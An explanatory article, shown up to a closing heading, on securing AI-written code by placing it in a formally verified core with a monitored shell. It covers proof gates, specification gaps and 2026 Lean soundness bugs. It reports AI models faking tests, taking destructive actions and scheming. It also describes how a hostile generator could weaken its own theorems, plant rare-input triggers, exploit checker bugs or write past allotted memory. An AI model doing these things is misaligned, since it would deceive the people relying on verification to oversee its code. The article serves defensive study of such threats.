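# Splitting AI-written software into a formally verified core and a monitored shell

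## What the split is and why anyone would make it

Splitting a program into a formally verified core and a monitored shell is meant for software written by an AI model that nobody has good reason to trust. The core holds the components whose requirements can be stated mathematically, and code enters it only with a machine-checked proof that it meets those requirements. The AI model, called the generator, usually writes the proofs as well as the code. The shell holds everything else, including glue code, input and output, configuration and the user interface. Nobody has a proof about the shell, so operators monitor it with other AI models, repeated sampling and human reviewers.

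### Too much code from an author nobody can vouch for

In May 2026, the AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

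People don't read code any faster than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their number of pull requests (proposed changes that someone should read before they are added to the main code). Output roughly doubled, and so did the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

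The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against alarm. But He and colleagues warn that this measure doesn't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and a backdoor that nobody has noticed causes no reversals. Anthropic ran its own automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves most of them uncaught. Some teams no longer have people read the code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

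This matters more because AI is an unreliable author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists documented AI behaviour: leaving implementations incomplete, faking tests, taking destructive actions, bypassing system controls, and scheming against the people in charge. AI-written programs are also getting bigger. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler boots Linux, but when de Moura wrote about it, AI could not yet prove it correct.

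### Specification, proof and checker

Here is a function that takes money out of an account, or leaves the account alone if there is too little in it.

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance: return balance - amount
    return balance
```

A tester might run it on a million pairs of numbers. A specification is a precise mathematical statement about every pair:

$$\text{for all integers } b, a:\quad b \ge 0 \text{ and } a \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le \text{withdraw}(b, a) \le b$$

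The function may assume the part before the arrow and must guarantee the part after it, which is that the new balance is never negative and never larger than the old one.

The proof checks each branch of the `if`. If *a* ≤ *b*, the function returns *b* − *a*, which is at least 0 because *a* ≤ *b*, and at most *b* because *a* ≥ 0. If *a* > *b*, the function returns *b*, which is at least 0 by assumption and trivially at most *b*. These are the only cases, so the claim holds for every pair, including pairs no tester would think to try.

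A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (a programming language that can also express theorems and their proofs) stores an argument like this as a chain of very small steps, each of which applies one of a fixed set of rules. The proof checker tests whether every step follows by a rule, so its result does not depend on the author's name, competence or motives. A generator could get a false theorem accepted only through a bug in the checker or a flaw in the logic, because a false claim has no valid chain of steps.

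So the trust moves to the checker, which can be tiny. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for the Metamath language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding the proof may still be enormously hard. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. Anyone who doubts Lean's checker can export the proof and run it through a different one, or write their own, as de Moura (2025) suggests. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of its kernel, the smallest trusted part of the checker, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

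This also works on real code. Lean reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a C compression library, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at any compression level, for any data up to a stated size. The theorem is only a few lines long, so a person can read it instead of the library, which is most of the appeal when there is too much code to read.

Even the toy example still has two gaps. A function that always returned 0, emptying every account, would also satisfy the specification above. And if a caller asks `withdraw` to take −50 out of a balance of 100, it returns 150. The theorem is still true, but the caller has broken its assumption.

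### Why the proof stops somewhere

The main reason for the split used to be the effort that formal verification takes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel (the inner part of an operating system) with a full proof of functional correctness, at roughly 10,000 lines of C. Tegmark and Omohundro call the work behind it a "gargantuan effort". By comparison, the company that He and colleagues studied has about 6.5 million lines of code.

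That reason is weakening. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have made formal methods practical in a way they were not five years ago. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an AI agent the requirements for a program that imitates a simple processor with 47 instructions. Within 30 minutes, with no further human help, the agent produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq and a working C++ program around them. This was one project with an unusually exact instruction manual, so the result may not carry over to other software, but the work of writing proofs probably won't always be an obstacle.

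Making proofs easier to produce does not help where nobody can state the theorem. For example, no formula captures "the settings page should be easy to follow". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in edge cases.

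The outside world is the other obstacle. `withdraw` is a pure function: it takes values, returns a value and does nothing else. Proof assistants handle pure functions directly. A program that only computed pure functions would be useless, though, since it could never read a file or answer a user. Disks fill up, and servers answer late or never. Fang and Xiong note that one can build a mathematical model of such operations inside a proof assistant, but then the theorem is about the model, and it tells the operator nothing about a disk that behaves differently. (Some researchers think the whole software stack should have proofs regardless.)

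### Core and shell

Given this, the split divides the program into a core and a shell. In a banking service, `withdraw` goes in the core. The code that receives the request, looks up the balance, saves the new one and draws the web page goes in the shell. The boundary is the line between the two parts, together with the calls and data that cross it.

This way of dividing a program is older than AI-written code. Programmers call it "functional core, imperative shell", and the Destroy All Software screencast *functional core imperative shell* shows it in a Twitter client. Pure functions manage the tweets, merge in new ones, remember the cursor position and turn tweets into text, while a surrounding layer handles the keyboard, screen, database and network. A Destroy All Software talk gives a smaller example, a job that emails users whose accounts have expired. One class decides which accounts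 have expired, and another fetches the users, passes them to the first class and sends the mail. The first class makes all the decisions without any dependencies of its own, and only plain values pass between the two. Google Testing Blog was still recommending the pattern in October 2025.

The split was originally meant to make testing easier. A function whose result depends only on its arguments can be tested without elaborate set-up, and for the same reason it is convenient to prove theorems about. Fang and Xiong divide their processor program this way, putting instruction decoding and arithmetic in the proved part and input and output in ordinary C++.

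The shell makes few decisions, so an honest programmer will probably get it right. That reassurance is lost when an AI writes the code, because the AI could be hostile, and a hostile author needs only one extra line to email the user list somewhere else. An effect is an operation that changes something outside the program, such as a payment or a disk write. A pure core has no effects, so the program can do harm only through the shell, which is the part without the proof. This is the most awkward fact about the design, and much of the machinery around the shell exists because of it.

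Sookocheff proposes a variant for AI-assisted programming, "Human in the Core, AI in the Shell", in which a person writes the core or at least understands all of it. In the verified version, the AI writes the core too, and people need to understand the core's specification. This scales better, provided the specification is right.

### Safety from checked outputs

Guaranteed-safe AI, a framework from Dalrymple and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the broader idea that one can get safety by checking what an AI produces without understanding the AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI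 was made or whether anyone can interpret it.

A verifier needs a world model to establish anything about outcomes, which are what people usually care about. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, it can establish only how outputs relate to inputs. But world models can be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be only (1 − ε)ⁿ confident in a proof that a system is safe for *n* steps. With ε at one in a thousand and *n* at a thousand, that is about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That seems right, though writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to hold.

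Tegmark and Omohundro make the more combative case, assuming an adversary cleverer than any human. They observe that even such an adversary cannot prove a falsehood. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which a program comes with a proof about its behaviour. Under their proposal, the AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, and people control the specification, with AI help. They want hardware that runs only code that comes with a proof.

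They also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it. This holds in principle for a finite machine whose behaviour someone has fully described, since one could check every state. But it doesn't help find a proof of feasible length, and it applies only if someone has stated the property, which nobody has done for most of the shell.

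The split keeps the small checker, and it still doesn't matter where the code came from. It gives up almost all of the world model, leaving the core with only a list of assumptions about inputs, like *a* ≥ 0. (Dalrymple and colleagues treat AI translation of code between languages similarly, with a world model made up of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.) The core's theorems therefore relate inputs to outputs and don't cover outcomes. The split also gives up uniform strength of verification. On the framework's scale of verifiers, from 0 to 10, only levels 8 and above count as strong. Formal proof is at 9, automated attack with generated inputs at 4 or 5, and ad hoc testing at 1, so a split program has a core at 9 and a shell far below that.

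### A fallible generator and an adversarial one

The value of the weaker checks depends on whether one assumes the generator is fallible or adversarial. A fallible generator makes mistakes without regard to the checks, while an adversarial one writes code designed to pass them and still do damage.

How reliably random testing finds faults depends on what we assume about the software's author. If an honest mistake affects one input in a thousand, 5,000 random tests will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the generator plants a fault that fires only on one particular 64-bit account number, the same tests have about three chances in ten quadrillion of hitting it.

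The proof about `withdraw` is equally good whether the generator is adversarial or only fallible, and this is true of no other check in the design. But an adversarial generator will search for whatever the proof leaves open, such as a specification that permits too much or a caller that can pass −50, while a fallible one finds these gaps only by accident.

Much of the behaviour that Bodkin and colleagues list looks more like corner-cutting than a carefully hidden backdoor, though the scheming they list is harder to dismiss. Assuming an adversary is best understood as a precaution, because an argument that holds against an adversary also covers honest mistakes, but not vice versa.

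### The trusted computing base

A proof is about a mathematical object, so it holds for the program running on a chip only if certain other things are correct. Security engineers call these things the trusted computing base. It includes the specification and the kernel of the proof checker. It does not include the AI that generates the code, and leaving the AI out is the purpose of the approach.

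Extraction, the automatic translation of proved definitions into an ordinary programming language, is usually trusted without proof. Fang and Xiong, for example, state that they assume their extraction tool preserves behaviour. But translation can introduce ordinary bugs. A `deposit` function proved correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, could still overflow when it runs as C++ with 64-bit integers, unless the specification bounds the balance.

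The proof also relies on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Engineers can reduce how much they have to trust some of these. For example, the C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs written in what *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* calls a realistic subset of C. Hardware is harder to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips.

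Whether the shell must be trusted depends on the boundary between it and the core. If the shell, which the AI wrote, can pass `withdraw` a negative amount or overwrite the memory where the core keeps its balances, then the proof holds for the running program only as long as the shell does neither.

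## How the core is written, proved and admitted

Fang and Xiong used Cursor, a commercial coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, to build a processor program. They describe every stage between the written requirement and the finished executable, so their account shows how a core is made.

### One instruction, from English to theorem

The program is an interpreter for RISC-V, an open standard that defines what each processor instruction must do. The agent received each of the 47 instructions as a passage from the manual. One instruction, JALR, jumps to another part of a program and saves the address to return to. It takes a 12-bit offset, a register *rs1* that holds a base address, and a register *rd* for the return address. The processor adds the offset to the base, clears the lowest bit of the sum so that the result is even, and continues from that address. It also writes *pc*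 + 4 into *rd*, where *pc* (the program counter) is the address of the current instruction and 4 is the instruction's length in bytes. If *pc* is 100, *rs1* holds 2000 and the offset is −5, the sum is 1995, so the processor jumps to 1994 and puts 104 in *rd*.

An analysis agent first turns the requirement into a coding plan written in English. The plan specifies the data types, lists the pure functions and the properties each must have, and names the operations that will stay in C++, such as input and output. When the requirement leaves a choice open, such as whether a comparison treats its numbers as signed, the agent must ask the user rather than pick a default.

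A real processor overwrites its registers, and a pure function can't overwrite anything. The plan gets around this by putting the whole machine into one record: 32 registers, the program counter, the memory, the control registers and a few flags. Each instruction becomes a function that takes the old record and returns a new one. Simplified, JALR looks like this:

```
def jalr(old, rd, rs1, offset):
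    link   = (old.pc + 4) % 2**32
    target = make_even(old.reg[rs1] + sign_extend(offset))
    return old.with_register(rd, link).with_pc(target)
```

The plan then lists what must be true of this function. Write *x*[*r*] for the contents of register *r*, and put a prime on anything that belongs to the new record. Three properties concern the result:

$$x'[rd] = (pc + 4) \bmod 2^{32} \quad \text{unless } rd = 0$$

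$$pc' = \text{make\_even}\big(x[rs1] + \text{sign\_extend}(\text{offset})\big)$$

$$pc' \bmod 2 = 0$$

Register 0 is an exception because in RISC-V it always reads as zero. Programmers sometimes write code that saves the return address before reading the base, which makes it jump to the wrong place if *rd* and *rs1* are the same register. In the second formula, *x*[*rs1*] is the value before the instruction, so code with this mistake cannot be proved to satisfy it.

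The remaining property is a frame property, which lists what the operation must not change. JALR may not change the memory, the control registers, the flags or any register other than *rd*. Without this property, a function could satisfy all three formulas above and also wipe the memory. People usually leave such properties out because they seem too obvious, and a hostile author could exploit the omission.

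These specifications can miss a bug in the code's helper functions because, as Fang and Xiong describe it, the required jump target is computed with the same helpers. For example, a 12-bit field stores −5 as 4091. If the generator's sign-extension helper failed to convert it back, the code would jump to 6090, the required target would also be 6090, and the proof would succeed. The theorem about *pc*′ is close to a restatement of the code. The evenness property is more independent, since it doesn't use the helpers, but it would also miss this bug because 6090 is even.

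### Proof, repair and assembly

A proving agent writes each property as a Rocq theorem and adds a script of proof steps. As Rocq runs the script, it keeps a proof state, a list of the facts available and the goals left to prove. For the evenness property, the script expands the definition of JALR until the only goal left is that `make_even` returns an even number. The script then proves this goal by applying a small theorem that the agent proved earlier.

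When a step fails, the agent gets Rocq's error and the proof state at that point. A type error in the code goes back to the coding agent, and a stuck proof goes back to the proving agent. After a set number of failed repairs, the agent stops patching the script and checks the theorem, the function and the data types against the original requirement. It may rewrite any of the three. If a fresh proof also fails, the system asks a person for help, though this never happened in this run.

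Fang and Xiong's method lets the generator rewrite the theorem. This helps when the generator has made a mistake, since proofs often fail because the theorem was stated wrongly. But a generator working against its operators could use the same step to weaken the theorem until it was easy to prove, so the method depends on the generator not being adversarial.

Next, a function called `step` picks the right handler for each instruction. The agent proves that the whole machine always has exactly 32 registers, that register 0 stays zero, that the program counter stays between 0 and 2³², and that only memory instructions change memory. Each theorem holds for one step from any suitable state, so it holds for any number of steps.

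Finally, a tool called Crane extracts the definitions into C++ and discards the proofs, which the running program doesn't need. The Rocq source consists of 116 lines of types, 821 of functions and 922 of theorems and proofs. It became 2,848 lines of C++. The unproved host layer, which handles input, output and start-up, took another 88 lines, or 3% of the C++. An interpreter can have such a small shell because nearly all its work is calculation on its own records. A banking website would have far more code outside the core.

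Fang and Xiong tested the assembled program, including the host layer. It passed all 265 tests, and AFL++, a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program mutated inputs), ran 98.2 million inputs through it in 12 hours without a crash or a hang. Neither result is strong evidence that the program's answers are correct. A fuzzer used this way detects only crashes and hangs, so an interpreter that wrongly jumped to 6090 would pass. The tests could catch that error, but the LLM wrote them too, and if it misread the manual once, it may well have misread it again when writing the tests.

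Fang and Xiong also repeated the experiment with Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes each function's assumptions and guarantees beside the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. In the same 30 minutes, the agent wrote 2,070 lines of Dafny but did not get all of it verified. When the solver timed out, it gave no useful information about why, so the agent guessed at new conditions and ran into more time-outs. Fang and Xiong infer that provers like Rocq suit AI agents better because a failed step shows what is left to prove. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one run with each tool.

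### How often it works now

Estimating how often models succeed takes more than one program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with a specification, a solution in the language Rust and a proof in Verus, a solver-based verifier for Rust. It tests ten models. In the hardest task, the model sees only the English description and must supply all three parts. In another, it gets a correct specification and correct code and supplies only the proof.

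Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, returned to the proof-only task in October with Claude Opus 5.5. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they tested. The verifier translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, and agents then write Lean proofs, submitting each one for checking up to 40 times. They also ran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, attempted the full task on the problems from the website LeetCode, with several Opus 4.7 agents and a repair loop.

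| The AI supplies | Model and conditions | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, code and proof | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.76% of problems | Xie and colleagues |
| Specification, code and proof | Opus 4.7 agents with repair | 7.79% of samples, LeetCode problems only | Vempaty and colleagues |
| Proof only, in Verus | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.82% of problems | Xie and colleagues |
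| Proof only, in Verus | GPT-5.5, ten rounds of repair | 48.5% of a 200-problem subset | Xie and colleagues |
| Proof only, in Verus | Opus 5.5, up to ten attempts | 49 of the 50 longest | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| Proof only, in Lean | Opus 5.5, up to 40 checks | all 1,325 theorems | Serbanuta and colleagues |

Some of the improvement comes from letting the model retry with the verifier's error messages. On the 200-problem subset, GPT-5.5 reached only 20.5% with ten independent attempts, but 48.5% with ten rounds of error messages. The models have also improved, since Opus 5.5 got 18 of the 50 longest proofs right at the first attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues admit that the model may have seen the Verus proofs, which had been on GitHub since May, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. The score of 49 out of 50 also weakens the case against solvers that Fang and Xiong made from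 their Dafny run.

The proofs are also cheap. The median Lean proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole set cost $1,792. In a second full run, GPT-6 Luna, the weakest current model tested, proved 1,146 of the theorems and Opus 5.5 handled the rest, at a recorded cost of $643. Operators can save money this way because an accepted proof is equally valid whether a weak or a strong model wrote it.

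Both end-to-end figures come from models that predate Opus 5.5, and today's rate is probably a good deal higher. But better proof-writing doesn't remove the other bottleneck, which is writing correct specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%, so it could not have solved more than 57.16% end to end even if every proof had succeeded.

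Competition problems are also small. The median solution in VeriContest is 33 lines long, and Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed floating-point numbers or more complicated data structures. Most of the benchmarks compared in *P³* (2026) also draw on short exercises, and only a few draw on real code. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far their result carries over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

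*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test by verifying GPU kernels, the short, heavily tuned programs that do the arithmetic inside neural networks. (These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) Each kernel's specification is a plain version of the same calculation in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and the theorem is that the kernel and the PyTorch version always give the same result.

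A GPU program runs thousands of threads at once, so checking every possible interleaving is infeasible. LARK first proves that the program has no data races, meaning that between two synchronisation points no thread accesses a memory cell that another thread is writing. The order of the threads then makes no difference, and one can reason as if they ran one after another. An agent then regroups the instructions into larger blocks and proves that the regrouping doesn't change the program's behaviour and that the blocks compute the same result as the PyTorch version.

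Zhang and colleagues fixed the GPU programs in advance and measured only whether agents could prove them correct. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 programs that perform a single operation, and Opus 5.5 proved all five harder programs that combine several. Small models did much worse, with GPT-6 Luna proving 3 of the 12. The failed proofs ran out of budget. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty versions of verified programs, each with a single error, and LARK rejected all of them.

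Nine of ten programs taken from software in real use passed LARK's checks. In the tenth, one thread read a cell while another thread could be writing to it. The program discarded the value, so the race was harmless and no test on outputs would have revealed it, but LARK rejects any program with such a race. Nine of the ten programs also needed small changes in meaning before LARK could process them, such as treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit, so the theorems about them describe slightly altered programs.

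### What the proof gate has to check

The proof gate derives from Necula's proof-carrying code. Necula designed it for an operating system that has to run a small program from an untrusted source at full speed inside its kernel. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain memory. When a program arrives with its proof, the operating system computes from the program a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof proves this statement.

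Two details made this safe against a hostile author. The receiver wrote the theorem, so the author could not substitute an easier one. The theorem was also about the machine code that would run, so nobody had to trust a compiler. Fang and Xiong's pipeline has neither feature, since the generator states the theorems and the proofs concern Rocq functions that a tool later turns into C++. But it aims to prove much more than Necula's policies required, which was mostly memory safety, so a program could satisfy them and still give wrong answers.

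Serbanuta and colleagues restore the first feature by letting their agents fill in only the proof. The theorem and the machine-generated Lean around it must match the original byte for byte, and an agent that thinks a theorem is false can only return it with its reasons. A gate for an adversarial generator needs at least these restrictions, so that someone other than the generator controls the theorem.

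The gate must also check a proof's axioms, the statements it uses without proving them, because anything can be proved from a false axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including indirectly, and both LARK and Serbanuta and colleagues accept only Lean's three standard ones. These are general principles of mathematics, such as the principle that two propositions are equal if they imply each other. The check also catches `sorry`, the keyword that lets an author leave part of a proof unfinished, because Lean records the missing part as an axiom. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) reckoned that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

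A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Authors need them to automate routine proof steps. But metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, which checks the proof, so a hostile one has several ways to get a bad proof accepted. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. It checks an exported copy of the finished proof, away from the author's metaprograms. In December 2025 Rute described comparator as being in beta at best.

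The last precaution is to check the proof again with an independent kernel. The main one for Lean is nanoda. The *sonanoda* page of Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for such checkers, shows an experimental variant of nanoda rejecting all 49 invalid proofs in the collection and accepting 100 of the 102 valid ones.

### The proved text and the running program

Even if the proof is good, some tool still has to connect the proved text with the program that runs, and it can work in either direction.

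Fang and Xiong use Crane to translate the proved Rocq code into C++, and trust it to preserve the code's meaning. Crane turns Rocq's unlimited integers into 64-bit ones, so the overflow that could break `deposit` is a risk here too. Their program appears to be safe, but only narrowly. Register values are below 2³², so a sum needs at most 33 bits, and even the largest left shift in this instruction set, by 31 places, stays under the limit of 2⁶³. The product of two registers can exceed that limit, reaching almost 2⁶⁴, but RISC-V puts multiplication in a separate extension, which the agent was not asked to build. Someone who added it later could prove the new instruction correct in Rocq and still get wrong answers from the C++.

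This gap is avoidable in principle. Researchers have built an extraction tool for OCaml, another target that Fang and Xiong mention, and the tool has its own machine-checked proof, but an operator using C++ can rely only on tests.

Serbanuta and colleagues instead translate the Rust code into Lean, which keeps the running code as the author wrote it. But if the translator mistranslates the code, the agent proves a theorem about a different program. To look for such errors, they ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust original. For 27 of the problems, they had to re-encode the code or part of the specification before the translation would work. In one case, a floating-point square root became an integer one. They checked each change by testing, review or argument, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but under a strict gate the re-encoded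 code would have to be the code that runs.

LARK also translates upwards, from GPU programs into Lean. It then writes the result back out as program text, which must match the original byte for byte. An operator therefore has to trust only the part that writes text, which is about a quarter the size of the part that reads it. LARK refuses any program that uses unsupported instructions. Zhang and colleagues say they would rather refuse a correct program than prove a wrong theorem.

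They also list what remains to be trusted. The first item is that their model of the GPU matches the hardware, which they tested on real chips with random inputs. An agent wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch calculation, which was tested but not proved correct. The theorem is about exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding errors. Memory in the model is unlimited, so a program that writes past its allotted memory can still pass. This last gap is the worrying one if the generator is adversarial, because writing outside allotted memory is a standard way to attack other parts of a program.

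### When the checker is wrong

Fang and Xiong call it "structurally impossible" for a hallucinated implementation to pass verification while violating its specification, which is true as long as the checker has no bugs. In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs in Lean, most of them with help from AI.

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. One is enough to make all the checker's results unreliable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, someone who can prove that 0 equals 1 can use that to prove that `withdraw` never empties an account, even if it does.

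Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first fault. The kernel failed to check for undefined variables in one kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which describes the fix of 22 July, only a malicious metaprogram in the same process could exploit the fault, and comparator was not affected. Such a metaprogram could already do its damage in cruder ways, so the fault did not put anyone who followed the advice on dishonest proofs at risk.

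The second was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel had skipped a type check on part of certain data-type definitions, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that checking with comparator did not help. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar's proof got past it by also exploiting a different bug there. The developers released a fix on 28 July and advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers.

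More followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another soundness bug that also gets past comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two further ones. In the first, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models, the kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal could depend on which questions it had answered before. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from it, and nanoda caught both. In the second, the kernel could treat a malformed expression as harmless and skip a safeguard. This time nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. (The same release repaired a memory fault in the runtime under the kernel, and it requires a newer version of the arithmetic library that Lean relies on, since older versions can return wrong results.)

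Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault outside Lean's kernel. The security company, again using GPT-5.6, found that the compiled version of a function for cutting up text gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean has a command that settles a question by running compiled code and trusting the result, so the mismatch made it possible to prove a contradiction with that command. The command adds an extra entry to the list of axioms, so a gate that allows only the three standard axioms rejects the proof. The fault affects stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in the release candidate for 4.34.0.

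If a component of the core calls that text function, the compiled program can behave differently from what was proved, even though the theorem is true of the logical definition and the proof uses no extra axiom. The gate would not detect the difference. The two versions disagreed only for extremely large positions in the text, so honest code would almost never be affected, but a hostile generator could use such an input as a trigger. The remedy is to treat each library function with a hand-written compiled version as trusted code, and to test that version against the function's logical definition.

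Proof assistants other than Lean have also had soundness bugs. In 2026, people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, the prover used for Fang and Xiong's core, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many others have had them.

### Can a hostile generator get a false proof through?

These bugs matter mostly if the generator is adversarial, because exploiting one takes a strange, carefully built proof that an honest attempt to verify a sorting routine is very unlikely to produce. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote about the Collatz episode that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this would keep happening (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

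Kiran Gopinathan traced the Collatz proof to the kernel within three days, but that is not reassuring either. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for decades, so a sudden disproof was bound to attract attention. A bogus proof that a payment routine never overdraws an account would be easier to miss, because it would arrive among a thousand genuine ones and everybody would expect its conclusion to be true.

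The Lean developers replied in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the fault lay in Lean's implementation and not in its underlying theory. Lean's usual front end catches the malformed definition, so an attacker has to send it to the kernel directly from a metaprogram. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. They argue that independent checking still works because the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs. They have also promised more independent kernels and more hardening.

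The reply holds for July but is harder to defend for August, because one bogus proof got through both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Checkers aren't fully independent if their programmers follow the same reference design. The developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have the August fault. But it did have the July fault, because that part was ported from the official kernel, so Lean and lean4lean together would have missed an exploit of the July bug. An operator who assumes an adversarial generator should probably run all three checkers and keep them up to date.

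A generator can also attack only the checkers that receive its submissions. An operator can reject submissions containing metaprograms that interact with the kernel directly, which would have blocked the July exploit at submission. This restriction would be minor for a generator that only has to fill in proofs.

The operator's best advantage is being able to check a stored Lean proof again at any time, whereas a pass from Verus, as Serbanuta and colleagues note, is a solver's verdict that nobody can re-check outside Verus. After each kernel fix, an operator can run every stored proof through the repaired checker and find any that depended on the bug. There is no similar way to find a human reviewer's past mistakes. The re-check comes late, though, and code admitted on a false proof may already have been handling payments for months.

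## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A proof checker compares code with a specification, but nobody can build a tool that compares the specification with what people wanted, because their wishes exist only in their heads and in a few English sentences. Lahiri concludes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

### What "formally specifiable" means

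Like the specification of `withdraw`, that of any pure function *f* has an assumption about the input *x*, called the precondition *P*(*x*), and a guarantee about the output *y*, called the postcondition *Q*(*x*, *y*). The generator has to prove

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

A requirement is formally specifiable if someone can write *P* and *Q* in the prover's language so that *P* is true of exactly the inputs the function must handle and *Q* is true of exactly the outputs that the people who want the function would accept.

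If *Q* is too strict, correct code can't be proved, and somebody will look into why. A *Q* that is too loose is more dangerous, because wrong code gets a valid proof and nobody notices. A precondition *P* is instead dangerous when it is too strict, meaning that it assumes too much. If *P* is never true, any function satisfies the specification, and logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Xie and colleagues call a specification complete if every program that satisfies it is correct, which rules out both dangerous mistakes.

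The same specification can allow wrong results and exclude valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. An AI wrote the specification, and the verifier accepted the method. But the postcondition covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excludes "+", which the method is supposed to return unchanged.

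### Zero as the maximum of a list

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that people tend to run together when they call code verified. Did the verifier accept it? Does the proof refer to the specification? Does the specification capture the requirement? Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. Simplified, it looks like this in Dafny, where `ensures` introduces a postcondition:

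```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, r) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (r)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0. `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result be at least 0, so Dafny accepts the proof. The proof is genuine and refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't require the result to be the largest element of the list.

If the generator deletes the `ensures` line, Dafny has nothing to prove about the result and accepts the method again. It would do so even if the file contained a correct definition of `MaxCorrect`, because nothing would connect that definition to the method.

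A correct definition needs two conditions:

$$r \in \text{nums} \quad\text{and}\quad x \le r \text{ for every } x \in \text{nums}$$

The first condition alone would permit 5 and the second alone would permit 1,000, but together they permit only 7. The specification also needs the precondition that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest element. A precondition that the largest number comes first would be too strong, because a method that always returns the first element would then have a valid proof.

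### How often verified code has this problem

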